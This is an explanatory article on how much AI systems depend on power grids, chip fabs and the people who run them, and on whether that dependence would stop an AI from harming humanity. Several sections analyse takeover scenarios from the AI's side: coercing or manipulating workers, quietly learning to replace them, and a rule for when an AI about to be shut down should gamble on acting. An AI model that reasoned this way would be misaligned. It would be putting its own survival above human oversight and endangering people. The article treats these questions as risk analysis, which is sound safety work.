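# AI dependence on human-built infrastructure and on the people who run it

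## What AI systems run on and why it matters whom they need

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on infrastructure, the long-lived physical assets such as power grids, data centers, chip factories, mines and roads that make large-scale computing possible. At present they also depend on operators, the people who run, maintain, repair and replace those assets. The two needs usually occur together, but it is possible to need infrastructure without needing operators. A building with automatic lifts, for example, still needs lift shafts but no longer needs lift attendants. This raises the question of whether an AI that needs the power grid also needs the people who run it.

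The answer bears on an old hope about machines that outgrow their makers. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, a letter under the title *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler predicted that machines would come to hold supremacy over the world. He thought they would probably treat people kindly even so, much as people look after horses and dogs, because machines would go on needing people to feed them, mend them and bring new ones into being. (He ended, all the same, by urging his readers to destroy every machine.)

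That hope now extends to AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals over many steps and can act through software, machines or people. An agent that would stop working without its operators has a reason to keep them alive and able to work, whatever its other goals, while an agent that needs only the equipment lacks that reason.

### The physical chain behind one response

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Google engineers Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the electricity used to process a single text prompt to Gemini, Google's AI assistant. The main computation happens on an accelerator, a chip designed for neural network arithmetic. The accelerator is connected to a host machine, whose ordinary processor and memory keep it supplied with work. Other machines stand idle in case demand surges or equipment fails, and all the machines rely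 on cooling equipment and power converters. The median prompt used 0.24 watt-hours across all this equipment. A narrower count, mainly of the active accelerators, gave about 0.10 watt-hours, less than half as much. Technicians install the machines, trace faults and replace failed parts.

According to Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, air alone cannot cool a rack of servers that draws more than roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts, so data centers turn to liquid. Liquid cooling requires pumps, pipes and often a water supply, as well as mechanics to service them. Electricity comes from the grid through a substation. Plant staff run the generators, control-room staff match supply to demand, and line crews repair damage from storms and age. The prompt and the response travel over optical fiber, which technicians lay and, when it breaks, splice. Elsworth and colleagues left outside networks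 out of their count because Google does not control them, and even a company of that size hands its traffic to other people's equipment soon after it leaves the building.

Accelerators wear out and go out of date, so AI systems also depend on chip fabs, the factories that make semiconductor chips. Engineers there tune hundreds of manufacturing steps, and technicians keep the tools working. One of those tools, the lithography machine, uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Specialists from its manufacturer assemble and service it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress, traced the supply chain further back in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, to wafer makers and the specialized mines that supply high-purity quartz. Miners dig the quartz, refinery workers purify the silicon, and drivers carry materials between sites on roads that other crews keep open.

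The supply chain is also circular. Mines need electricity, the grid's control rooms need computers, those computers need chips from a fab, and the fab needs mined materials. An AI that secured one data center and its power plant would have working machines but no means of making new ones.

### Operating, maintaining, replacing and expanding

The people along this chain do four kinds of work. Operating means running an asset from hour to hour. Maintaining means inspecting and repairing it. Replacing means installing a new asset or major part when the old one reaches the end of its life. Expanding means adding capacity. Butler imagined much the same division, in which people would feed the machines, set them right when sick, bury their dead or work the remains into new machines, and attend the birth of their young.

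| Kind of work | Power grid | Data center | Chip fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | Match generation to demand, route power around faults | Watch alarms, move work off faulty machines | Schedule wafers through the tools, adjust settings |
| Maintaining | Inspect and repair lines and transformers | Swap failed parts, service pumps and backup power | Clean, recalibrate and repair tools |
| Replacing | Install a new transformer for an old one | Take out worn or outdated servers, put in new ones | Install new tools in place of old ones |
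| Expanding | Build power plants and lines | Put up new buildings and connect them to power and fiber | Build and equip a new factory |

Software can take over some infrastructure work much sooner than the rest. Cruzes describes a control loop in which sensors report the state of data centers, networks and energy systems, AI agents decide what to change, and a simulation of the site checks each decision before any equipment acts on it. Such a loop can do much of the operating work, but not physical repairs such as replacing a pump. An AI agent could therefore run a data center's controls without help and still rely on people for every repair. It might not notice a shortage of repair workers until something broke, and how soon that happened would depend on failure rates.

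Cruzes, who examines which countries can run AI for themselves, distinguishes legal sovereignty, which covers ownership and jurisdiction, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to see what a system is doing, decide and act. A government can own a data center without being able to run it. An AI agent would be in a similar position if it had the passwords to a power station but no one to send to the turbine hall.

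### Why need might protect the needed

Evolutionary biologists have developed the idea that being needed keeps one safe in their work on why unrelated organisms help each other. The oldest models concern reciprocity: two individuals meet repeatedly, neither can leave, and each helps on condition that the other does. Later models allow partner choice, so either side can leave for someone else, which changes what holds the pair together. According to *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* (Arai, Tooby and Cosmides, 2022), natural selection favors switching when the best available alternative offers greater benefits than the current partner, even if the current partner has reciprocated faithfully.

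Switching partners usually involves some loss, because a new partner takes time to find and may turn out worse than expected. If the current partner is worth V per period, the best alternative is worth V′, and the loss from switching, spread over the same periods, is k, then staying is better as long as V is greater than V′ − k. A high k can keep a pair together even when one side has come to offer less than its rivals. The review *Game theory in biology* describes a related effect: partner switching can favor cheating, since a cheat can exploit one partner after another, and a loss from switching counteracts this.

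A partner's importance thus depends on how hard they are to replace as well as on what they contribute. The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1996) illustrated this with a person, X, who has two associates in trouble, Y and Z, and can help only one. Z gives X larger benefits than Y does, but others nearby could supply what Z supplies, and nobody else could supply what Y supplies. X therefore does better to rescue Y. On this account, someone who is easy to replace is extremely vulnerable to desertion, however useful they have been.

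Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, turned this into an inequality. Two partners trade favors round after round. Each favor costs the giver c and is worth b to the receiver, so a round of mutual help brings each of them b − c. The chance of a further round is w, which makes the expected number of rounds 1/(1 − w). Now one partner is about to drop out, through injury, say, and the other can pay a one-time cost a to raise that partner's chance of staying available by Δw. If the partner is lost anyway, a replacement of equal quality turns up with probability f. When nobody is watching, the rescue is worth its cost only if

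(1 − f) × Δw × (b − c) / (1 − w) > a.

With Barclay's illustrative values of b = 3, c = 1, w = 0.3 and a = 1, and help that makes the partner certain to survive (Δw = 0.7), the left side is 2(1 − f). The rescue is therefore worthwhile only if f, the chance of finding a replacement, is below one half. At f = 1 the left side is zero, so no rescue is worthwhile, however large the benefits.

For an AI agent and the operators of a power grid, f would be the chance that the agent could keep the grid working without them, for instance by using robots. If the agent had a good substitute for the operators, their work would not protect them, even if it were the most important job in the economy.

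Barclay found that an audience usually reverses the effect. When onlookers will hold a refusal to help against the refuser, easy replacement tends to increase helping, because the onlookers are possible future partners. An AI agent would have this motive only as long as it expected to need the people watching. The inequality also concerns only whether a partner stays alive and able to contribute. It gives no reason to leave that partner free or content, a limit that Butler's comparison with horses and dogs illustrates.

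Dependence is most secure where both sides have lost the ability to leave. *Biological trade and markets* (Hammerstein and Noë, 2016) describes bullhorn acacias and the ants that live in their hollow thorns. The tree feeds the ants nectar that contains almost no sucrose, and the ants depend on it because they can no longer digest sucrose. The ants defend the tree, whose leaves no longer contain the alkaloids that other acacias use against plant-eaters. Evolution removed the alternatives for both, whereas AI systems depend on operators because nobody has yet built an adequate substitute, which is a less durable reason.

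### Whether the logic carries over to AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, doubts that this logic would protect people for long. He argues that reciprocity makes sense only while humans can benefit AIs. Once AI systems are far more capable than any person, they would gain little from working with people, just as people seldom cooperate with ravens, but they could still gain from working with one another. Likewise, a mixed group of humans and AIs will lose out to a group of AIs alone unless the humans add something. Hendrycks concludes that people and AIs would lack the interdependence that makes cooperation worthwhile, and that competition would also disadvantage AIs that rely heavily on people.

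The comparison with ravens assumes part of its conclusion, because ravens, unlike people, do not repair power lines. An agent could reason better than every human engineer and still gain a great deal from a line crew if it had no other way to get a cable back on its pylon. The crew should be compared with the agent's best substitute for it, and superior intelligence settles that comparison only if it also produces the substitute. Hendrycks's point about competition is harder to answer. If systems that need fewer human hands are cheaper to run, companies will prefer them, and the need for people will shrink without any agent intending it.

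A recent model puts numbers on both possibilities. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, imagine competing families of AI systems that shared failures sometimes knock out, for example a fault in infrastructure that they all use. A system can spend some of its resources on helping people, which slows its own spread. People may then restore the helpful systems first after a failure. Helping works like an insurance premium, and selection can favor paying it. But this holds only if people can tell which systems have helped and if the systems cannot restore themselves too well. With p for the chance of a failure in each generation of AI systems and c for the cost of helping, as a share of normal reproduction, selection favors no helping at all once the systems' own capacity for restoration, relative to the human capacity, reaches

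p / ((1 − p) × c).

If failures occur in 2 percent of generations and helping reduces a system's fitness by 10 percent, the limit is about 0.20. In this model, once systems can do for themselves a fifth of what people do for them, selection no longer favors helping, even if people identify the helpful systems perfectly.

The outlook is more reassuring at the other end of the range, where AI systems cannot restore themselves. Lo and Zhao prove that, under their assumptions, the human population cannot then shrink to zero. As the number of people falls, fewer repairs get done, each failure cuts the AI population more deeply, and the AI population does less harm to people. This protects human survival but not human welfare, since the systems may still do people net harm for long periods. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody has good estimates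 of the quantities involved. The AI systems in their model also evolve without planning ahead, whereas an AI agent might foresee its dependence and work to end it.

In late 2026 AI systems still depend heavily on people for physical work. People build and repair nearly everything the systems run on, from quartz mines to cooling pumps. AI has progressed fastest in software, where agents now carry out long tasks, sometimes in very large numbers. Lo and Zhao note that in September 2026 OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AI systems would need a far broader set of abilities to survive and grow with no people alive, and Cotra judged in January 2026 that they clearly did not have them.

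## Depending on infrastructure and depending on the people who run it

Two thought experiments separate an AI agent's dependence on infrastructure from its dependence on the people who run it. In the first, a power station disappears but its staff are unharmed. How much the agent loses measures its dependence on infrastructure. In the second, the staff disappear but the station remains intact and fuelled. The agent's dependence on operators is how much it loses even with the best available substitute for the missing staff, which might be software, robots or other people.

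Cotra applies the second experiment to the whole chain of mines, factories, power plants and data centers. Her term "self-sufficient AI" refers to AI systems and physical infrastructure that could sustain themselves and keep growing if every human died. This standard is pass-or-fail and has no time limit. For one asset over a fixed period, though, dependence is a matter of degree, and an agent may depend heavily on a machine but only slightly on the people who run it.

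### How need and alternatives combine

A much-cited theory from sociology explains why the substitute belongs in the definition. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, proposed that the dependence of one person or group, A, on another, B, increases with how much A wants what B helps to provide and decreases with how easily A can get it elsewhere. Emerson also considers the difficulty of using the alternatives. For example, an employee who could take another job close to home depends less on their present employer than one who would have to travel far for another job.

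In this theory, B's power over A is the amount of A's resistance that B could overcome, and it equals A's dependence on B. This power can extend beyond whatever A needs B for. Emerson notes that someone who relies on a partner for love and respect may let that partner draw them into crime. Likewise, if an AI agent depended on its operators for electricity, they could bargain with it over unrelated matters, such as their own freedom.

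One party can become less dependent on another without any change in the other party, as in the evolutionary models of partner choice. Emerson imagines two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with until A meets a third child. A now needs B less, and Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate their games.

People also depend on AI systems, so each side can have power over the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes organizations that keep the legal authority and physical access to switch off an AI system but find it hard to do so because they have no workable alternative. Emerson argues that when two sides depend on each other equally, each still has power over the other. When one side depends more, the relationship tends to change. The weaker side can want less from the relationship, look elsewhere for what it needs, give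 the stronger side more reason to value the relationship, or join with others to close off the stronger side's alternatives. For example, an agent that depends more on its operators than they do on it could build robots instead of relying on them, while operators who are more dependent on an agent could form a union.

### A worked example

Emerson left open exactly how wants and alternatives combine, calling this an empirical question. The following formula is therefore only an illustration. Over a chosen period,

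dependence on operators = the smaller of (a) the value lost if they leave and (b) the cost of the best substitute.

The reasoning is that an agent without its operators can either accept the loss or spend resources on replacing them, and it will choose whichever leaves it better off.

In a hypothetical example, a power plant with its operators yields 100 units a year of whatever the agent values. Without them, it yields 30 in the first year and nothing after that. The agent can immediately get an equally good substitute by giving up 150 units once.

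| | One year | Two years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the plant with its operators | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Value lost if they leave and nothing replaces them | 70 | 170 | 970 |
| Dependence on operators if the substitute costs 150 | 70 | 150 | 150 |
| Dependence on operators if the substitute costs 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Over one year the agent would rather lose 70 than pay 150 for the substitute, so its dependence on the operators is 70. Over ten years it would rather pay 150 than lose 970, so its dependence is 150. The substitute becomes the cheaper choice after about a year and ten months. If the substitute's cost falls to 5, the agent's dependence on the operators also falls to 5. The plant is still worth 1,000 over ten years, and an agent with no other source of power would lose all of that if the plant disappeared. The operators' contribution is also unchanged, since an unattended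 plant would still lose 970 of its value over the ten years.

Dependence is greater if the substitute is not available at once. Suppose it takes two years to arrive. The agent then loses 70 in the first year and 100 in the second before it gets any help, and this loss belongs in the cost of the substitute. Dependence over ten years rises to 320 with the expensive substitute and 175 with the cheap one. Cotra describes a similar situation for AI as a whole. AI systems might in principle be able to run power plants through robots while people still did the physical work. If everyone then died suddenly, the systems might struggle to build and deploy the robots in time, though she allows that they might find a creative way out. An agent that could choose when the operators stopped working would have the robots built beforehand and avoid most of the loss.

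Doubt about whether the substitute will work raises its expected cost, as delay does. If the cheap substitute has a one-in-ten chance of not working at all, and the agent cannot try again, the expected cost is 5 plus a tenth of 970, or 102. A low purchase price does little to free the agent from its operators until the agent has good evidence that the substitute works.

### Which people, and on what terms

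Many of the people who built today's infrastructure are dead. Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, observe that new infrastructure grows on top of old, as when optical fibers run along old railroad lines. An AI agent that sends data through those fibers benefits from the work of the people who cleared the route. It does not need them now, and nothing it does can affect whether they did that work. When an asset wears out, the agent needs living people with the right skills to rebuild it.

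The size of the dependence also varies with who is missing. Suppose a crew of 20 runs the plant in the example, and another trained crew would take over for 40. The agent's dependence on the present crew over ten years is 40. If all human operators left, only the machine substitute at 150 would remain, so the agent's dependence on human operators in general is 150. Dependence on a larger group can never be smaller than dependence on part of it, because removing more people also removes possible replacements. So an agent could need human operators badly and still have little reason to keep any particular crew.

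More people can serve as replacements when the work requires less skill. In the June 2026 debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee distinguish specialists from workers with no special training whom an AI directs through cameras and earpieces. If the AI has the expertise, it can replace a specialist with almost any able-bodied person, so it depends less on specialists but still needs people to do the physical work.

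Each worker in a crew may be easy to replace even though the crew as a whole is not. Suppose that replacing any one of the 20 operators costs 1, because the other 19 train the newcomer and cover the gaps. Replacing all 20 one at a time then costs 20, half of what a new crew costs. If everyone leaves together, nobody remains to do the training. Workers in this position can gain power by acting together, and Emerson gives the organization of labor as a historical example of such a coalition. They keep that power only if they stay united, because an agent that could settle with the operators one by one would face a demand worth at most 1 from each.

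An AI civilization could also depend on some people without depending on humanity as a whole. Cotra asked whether a sizable one could get by with only thousands of people if it had millions of robots. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, thought it would need tens of millions of people, though he was unsure and did not rule out hundreds of millions. He reasoned that the tasks left for people are scattered around the world. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile where robots can do 99 percent of the work, somebody still has to be there to do the remaining 1 percent.

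Tens of millions of people would be about one percent of the world's population, or less. The AI would also need farmers and doctors to support these workers, unless machines provided the food and care, and children to replace them as they grew old. Even several times Lee's figure would leave out most people now alive, so a need for human labor could protect a working population without protecting everyone else.

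An agent may need people's work without needing their consent. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. She notes that they might manipulate or coerce some people into supplying what they need. Emerson's theory allows for this because the operators can depend on the agent too. If it controls their food or can credibly threaten their families, they may need its goodwill more than it needs their labor, and the agent then has the advantage in power.

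An agent that coerces workers must watch them, because they may work slowly or hide faults, as occupying armies have found on seized railways and in mines. Coerced labor is therefore less valuable, at least where the work takes judgment that a supervisor cannot easily check. When Lee imagined a society in which an AI told people exactly what to do, he specified that the workers were willing, and added that he hoped people would not put up with it.

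### A road, a dam, a control room and a chip fab

A road needs little attention from hour to hour. If it disappears, trucks must take a longer route or stop, although road crews with machines and materials can build another. Traffic still flows as usual the morning after the crews disappear, but snow, landslides and potholes then close the road a stretch at a time. An agent that moves goods by truck may therefore depend heavily on the road and hardly at all on the crews over a month, but over decades it depends on both. One crew can usually take over from another because much of the work is the same on all roads.

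People who use power from a hydroelectric dam at first depend much more on the dam than on its staff. If the dam vanished, the staff could do little to restore the power for years. The turbines might keep turning for some time without staff, because gravity delivers the water and the plant needs no fuel deliveries, but debris would collect at the intakes and bearings would wear down. Much of the staff's value lies in handling rare emergencies. During a flood, for example, someone may have to open a jammed gate, and failing to do so could destroy the dam.

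Machines can already do some of the work of dam operators. According to *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), crawling robots, drones and underwater vehicles monitor the condition of structures in water systems and keep people out of dangerous places. A crew still has to repair the cracks the robots find.

In a grid control room, the people matter more than the room and its equipment. Staff who lose their desks and screens can move to a backup room if the company has one, but without staff, nobody keeps supply and demand in balance, even if all the equipment works. AI systems make that work harder. Cruzes reports that AI data centers draw tens to hundreds of megawatts per site, and that rapid, large swings in their demand can challenge grid stability.

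Control-room staff might nonetheless be the easiest of these operators for an AI agent to replace, because most of their work is reading measurements and sending instructions. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a trained model can run as many separate copies without being retrained, although each copy still requires computing power, energy and maintenance. An agent could staff the control room with copies of itself, but those copies could not do physical work such as climbing a pylon. Emerson thought that scarcity was decisive in how highly a group values a role. By that standard, the line crew may come to have more power over an AI than the control-room staff do, even if a mistake in the control room can black out a whole region.

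A chip fab scores high on both tests. Its staff cannot make advanced chips without the plant, though their knowledge would help in building a new one. Lee imagined everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing but leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the fabs. The obstacle is tacit knowledge, which experienced workers have but nobody has written down, such as the settings that keep a particular machine from producing a particular fault. Billions of people remain in Lee's scenario, so it tests dependence on the current operators, not on operators in general.

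Lee's "decades" is a guess by someone who does not claim to know the industry well. Cotra replied that by then companies will have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, or that more capable systems could relearn it by trial and error. In the worked example's terms, she expects the cost of the substitute to fall while the staff are still there.

Many of the people a fab needs work outside it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that chip foundries depend on foreign equipment and materials, and that the equipment makers rely on specialized components from other countries. An agent that replaced everyone inside the plant would still have to consider whether it could replace the people at the company that services its lithography machines, and then those at that company's suppliers.

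### Whether equipment and people form a single system

Some scholars would object that the second thought experiment makes no sense, because infrastructure includes the people who run it and so can't stay intact without them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) counts the specialized technical labor that maintains and scales AI systems as part of AI infrastructure. This version of the objection is mostly about words. We can call everything except the staff "equipment", and it is still an open question whether the equipment would work without them.

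Star and Ruhleder go further and argue that equipment becomes infrastructure only in relation to organized practices. The water supply is infrastructure to a cook making dinner, but to a plumber it is the thing that needs fixing. On this view, a dam that nobody used would be just a wall across a river. The point is a good one, but it concerns users, who need not be operators or even human. An AI agent that ran its computers on power from the dam would be a user, so the dam would still be infrastructure for the agent after the staff had gone.

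Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, treats electric power as one system whose parts include turbines and high-voltage grids but also utility managers, engineering schools, banks, regulators and public opinion. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had a single consolidated electricity supply, while Greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 49 types of supply system and 10 different frequencies. Hughes attributed the difference to laws that kept electricity companies within the old boundaries of local government, not to any fault in British engineering. An outsider who took over London's power stations would probably have needed far more local knowledge than one who took over Chicago's, so these laws probably made London's operators harder to replace.

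Changing one part of such a system can also disrupt others. Hughes cites ships, where iron hulls and electric motors created magnetic fields that threw off the compass. Inventors then had to develop the gyrocompass, which works without magnetism. Similarly, replacing a plant's staff with robots could mean rebuilding valves and stairways if they suit only human bodies, and the cost of the robots should include that work.

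The two kinds of dependence are still not the same everywhere, because how far equipment can be separated from the people who run it varies with the asset and the period. In the worked example, the two would be completely inseparable if the plant stopped the moment its operators left and no substitute cost less than 1,000. The agent's dependence on the operators over ten years would then be 1,000, the same as its dependence on the plant. Anything the plant can produce unattended, or any cheaper substitute, makes the dependence on the operators smaller than the dependence on the plant. For a road over one month, the difference is nearly the road's whole value, while for a chip fab today it may be small.

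A longer period can widen or narrow the difference, because it gives equipment more time to break down and the agent more time to develop a substitute. Both processes are hard to measure in advance. Star and Ruhleder note that people normally notice infrastructure only when it fails, and the same may be true of the work that keeps it going. Cotra expects a period in which people still do scattered tasks along the AI supply chain and nobody can tell exactly how hard they would be to replace. Companies could partly find out through trials, such as running a plant for a month with its staff on standby, but they would learn little about parts that last for years.

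## The argument that an AI could not afford to lose humans

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect the worst. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a very capable AI looks at least as deadly as a moment when "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, replied with the essay *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI powerful enough to remake society.

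The argument starts from the fact that both sides can lose a conflict. An AI that killed everyone would lose the people who keep it running.

### The argument in steps

The essay is in ordinary prose, but its reasoning amounts to five premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI has long-term goals.
2. It can pursue those goals only if it survives.
3. To survive, it needs electricity from the grid and a supply of new chips.
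4. People run the grid and make the chips.
5. The AI has not tested any substitute for those people.
6. Therefore, an AI that killed everyone would probably destroy itself.

To support the third and fourth premises, AI Impacts cites the chip supply chain, one of the most complicated ever created. Only a few companies can carry out each step, and they are spread around the world. Much of their engineers' knowledge is tacit, and other organizations have struggled to copy it.

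Near the start of its essay, AI Impacts claims that killing all humans would be suicide for the AI, but by the end it describes this as a risk of suicide. The fifth premise supports only the weaker claim, because an untested substitute might still work.

Yudkowsky's line also describes how bad a defeat would be, but not when it would happen. An AI that had already built its own factories and power plants could inflict that defeat and keep operating. AI Impacts is answering a version of the claim in which everyone dies while society is still much like today's.

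### Whether the AI would care about surviving

AI Impacts considers the objection that an AI might not mind dooming itself. It replies that Yudkowsky already assumes an AI with long-term goals, which give it a reason to survive. The argument would not apply to an AI without such goals, but that AI would also have less reason to attack. The usual explanation of why an AI might attack people is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would all benefit from gaining resources and power. An AI that cared only about finishing today's task would gain little from either.

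The reply does not cover every case. AI Impacts acknowledges that some people kill others and then themselves, and that an AI might do something similar. An AI could also have a long-term goal that does not require its own survival. If its goal were that a certain forest never be cut down, a world with no people and no computers would satisfy it. The first premise would then be true and the second false.

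The argument also depends on what the AI believes. In the online discussion *Wanted*, which invited arguments that AIs will need humans, a reader asked whether it would count if an AI merely believed that it needed people. Such a belief would restrain the AI for as long as the AI held it. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because an AI that wrongly thought it could manage alone would have no reason to hold back, and it would perish along with everyone else.

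### Partial remedies for the loss of power and chips

One reader of the essay agreed that a power-seeking AI would need people for more than zero days, and thought it was interesting to ask how many. But the reader complained that AI Impacts had not tried to solve the problem from the AI's point of view, and had therefore missed obvious partial solutions.

Such remedies are easy to find. An AI needs much less electricity than the whole grid supplies, and a data center with its own power plant or solar farm might provide enough. The AI could also go without new chips for a while. AI Impacts estimates that graphics processors, the most common type of AI accelerator, last about five to seven years. But an AI that could get by on one percent of the world's accelerators could keep the rest as spares. A hundred chips used one after another, at six years each, would last 600 years in theory, though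 much less in practice, because parts also age in storage and something has to install them. Still, the AI might have decades to learn how to make new chips, rather than the few years the essay implies.

These remedies would give the AI more time but would not make it self-sufficient, because solar farms and cooling pumps also break and the AI would need some way to repair them. They still weaken the third premise, because the AI would not need to replace the entire supply chain on the first day.

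### Learning the work and testing it

AI Impacts concedes that an AI might work out how to do everything its operators do, but it could not be confident that it had without trying. Suppose it had to take over 100 steps in the supply chain, and each untested replacement had a 99 percent chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 would work is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. An AI with plenty of spares could improve its chances by retrying the steps that failed, but one that would shut down at the first failure would have only the 37 percent chance.

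Better robots would help less than one might expect, because even a robot with perfect hands would have to learn each job. AI Impacts points out that most people have hands capable of any manual job, yet find the particular skills hard to learn.

The AI could practise first, but AI Impacts thinks that people would notice. It may be very hard to tell whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its goals, but much easier to tell whether it is making semiconductors or maintaining its own power grid. People might even ask for a test themselves, for example by having the AI design von Neumann probes (hypothetical spacecraft that build copies of themselves), which AI Impacts calls an obviously dangerous request.

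This reply assumes that people would treat such tests as a warning. But a chipmaker that wants lower costs has good reason to automate its fab, and it would probably promote the results to investors. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on experienced workers' know-how for this reason. An AI could then learn from ordinary business records which jobs machines can do, without running secret experiments. People would see every step and might not object to any of them.

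Waiting also carries a risk that AI Impacts does not weigh. While the AI waits, people might shut it down or build a rival. As a simple illustration, let p be the chance that the AI's untested substitutes would work if it acted now. Let s be the chance that it could finish its tests, without anyone stopping it, and end up with substitutes that work. An AI that cared only about its long-term survival, and saw these as its only options, would wait if

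s > p.

An AI with p = 0.2 and s = 0.9 waits. If it expects people to switch it off next week, s might fall to 0.1, and the gamble becomes the better choice. The argument therefore offers the least protection against an AI that thinks it is about to lose. An AI that is firmly in control has an s close to 1 and can wait until it is nearly certain the gamble would succeed.

### Getting people to cooperate

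An AI could also coerce or persuade skilled people to keep working until it had learned their skills. AI Impacts accepts that this could work if all the relevant people cooperated. It thinks getting their cooperation would be much harder than winning over a small, hand-picked group, since the skilled people live all over the world and may have very different political beliefs.

But an AI that acts through companies might not need to persuade workers of anything unusual. Engineers in a chip factory already cooperate with thousands of strangers in other countries because their employers pay them. They could go on doing so without knowing who ultimately placed the orders or what the customer planned to do in thirty years. The AI would need to persuade people on a global scale only if the workers learned of its intentions and objected to them.

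The AI might also reduce the number of specialists it has to win over. An interview by Luisa Rodriguez raises the possibility that superintelligent systems could coach unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones. Each specialist would then have less power to stop the AI by refusing to help.

### A solar panel and two robots

In June 2025, Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would learn the way the human brain does, described two answers to this argument. In the first, AI systems gain power, the world spends a few decades building more chips and robots, and humans go extinct only after that. In the second, which is Byrnes's own view, AGIs could wipe out humanity after very little preparation and work their way back to running the world by themselves. Byrnes expects AI that can survive indefinitely without people to arrive almost as soon as AGI does, but thinks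 the first answer would be enough reason to worry about AI even if the second is wrong.

In a later online discussion, Byrnes defended the second answer with a thought experiment in which every human dies at once and one AI remains. The AI is about as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, runs on a single solar-powered chip, and controls two robots remotely. Whenever the robots find another chip and solar cell, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots can also build more robots from scavenged parts. One critic thought such an AI would fail within weeks or months, and Byrnes asked what exactly would break.

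The critic answered that even if the AI could make chips, the power generators would break and leave it without electricity within two weeks at most. Byrnes pointed out that the solar panel was in the story so that the AI would not need the grid. Many home solar systems shut themselves off when the grid fails, but Byrnes thought a resourceful electrical engineer could get around this with the electronics already attached to the panel, some wire and car batteries, and that an AI as able as von Neumann could do the same with a robot. The critic said he had assumed grid power, and agreed that an AI that did not need it could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly.

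That concession settled only a limited point, because Byrnes had said that the scenario was not necessarily realistic and was meant only to find where the two disagreed. The scenario shows that losing the grid would not have to be fatal to every AI, but whether the survivor could recover depends on the assumptions about chips, robots and skill.

The most doubtful assumption is that one chip can run a human-level AI. Byrnes believes that a new kind of AI, unlike today's large language models, will need only about one gaming graphics card to think at human speed. If he is right, existing chips could run hundreds of millions of these AIs. But he is guessing about an algorithm that nobody has discovered, and a rough estimate suggests it would need far more memory. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and storing one byte for each would take 100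 terabytes, thousands of times what a gaming card holds. A synapse may not correspond to a byte, so this estimate does not refute Byrnes. But if it is even roughly right, the surviving AI would need a hall full of accelerators and a solar farm to power them.

The robots must be able to build more robots from scrap, and to do so faster than they break down. Going from two robots to a million takes 19 doublings, which would take 19 years at one doubling a year, or less than five at one every three months. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because no robots have ever reproduced in this way. The robots would be most vulnerable at the start, when an accident that destroyed the original pair would leave none to build more.

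Byrnes and AI Impacts hold nearly opposite views on how hard skills are to learn. Byrnes observes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without a research project, and expects an AGI to do the same. AI Impacts stresses how long people take to learn a trade. Both could be right, since controlling a robot arm is much easier than making the chip inside it. Scavenging would let the AI put off the hardest manufacturing for years, but not forever.

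Even if the AI recovered, it would have given up a working world economy and started again with salvage. That setback might be nearly as bad as death for an AI with plans for the next decade, but a 50-year delay takes up only 0.005 percent of the time for an AI with plans for the next million years. The long-term goals in the first premise therefore make survival more important and delay less important. The chance that the recovery fails, rather than the delay, should deter such an AI.

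### How Yudkowsky and Soares answer

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with an online supplement of questions and answers. In the entry *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, they guess that an AI would use human infrastructure for as long as it needed to. It would run on existing computers, take control of existing industrial machines, and use existing robots to build more efficient robot factories, until it was completely self-sufficient. They add that humanity built a technological civilization after starting out naked on the savannah, while a superintelligence would begin with all of modern industry.

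On this account, the AI never faces the choice that AI Impacts describes, because people stay alive and at work as long as it needs them. Neither side holds that an AI would benefit from killing everyone while its power and chips still depended on human labor. They disagree about how long that period would last and whether people would see it coming to an end.

Yudkowsky had answered a similar objection earlier, in a session with listeners of the podcast Bankless, when one of them said that an AI could do nothing in the physical world without someone to act for it. According to the transcript, Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine a civilization of a billion von Neumanns, thinking 10,000 times as fast as people and connected to the internet. An hour spent waiting for a technician would equal more than a year of thought, and such a civilization would find human hands far too slow to rely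 on for long. Without having to tell anyone what was happening, it would first get people to do things for it, then use their work to build fast infrastructure of its own, after which it would not need them.

The fast infrastructure Yudkowsky had in mind was nanofactories, hypothetical machines that would build things with molecular precision. David Hoffman, one of the hosts, said this seemed to depend on technology that does not exist. Yudkowsky replied that the AI only had to be smart enough to invent that technology.

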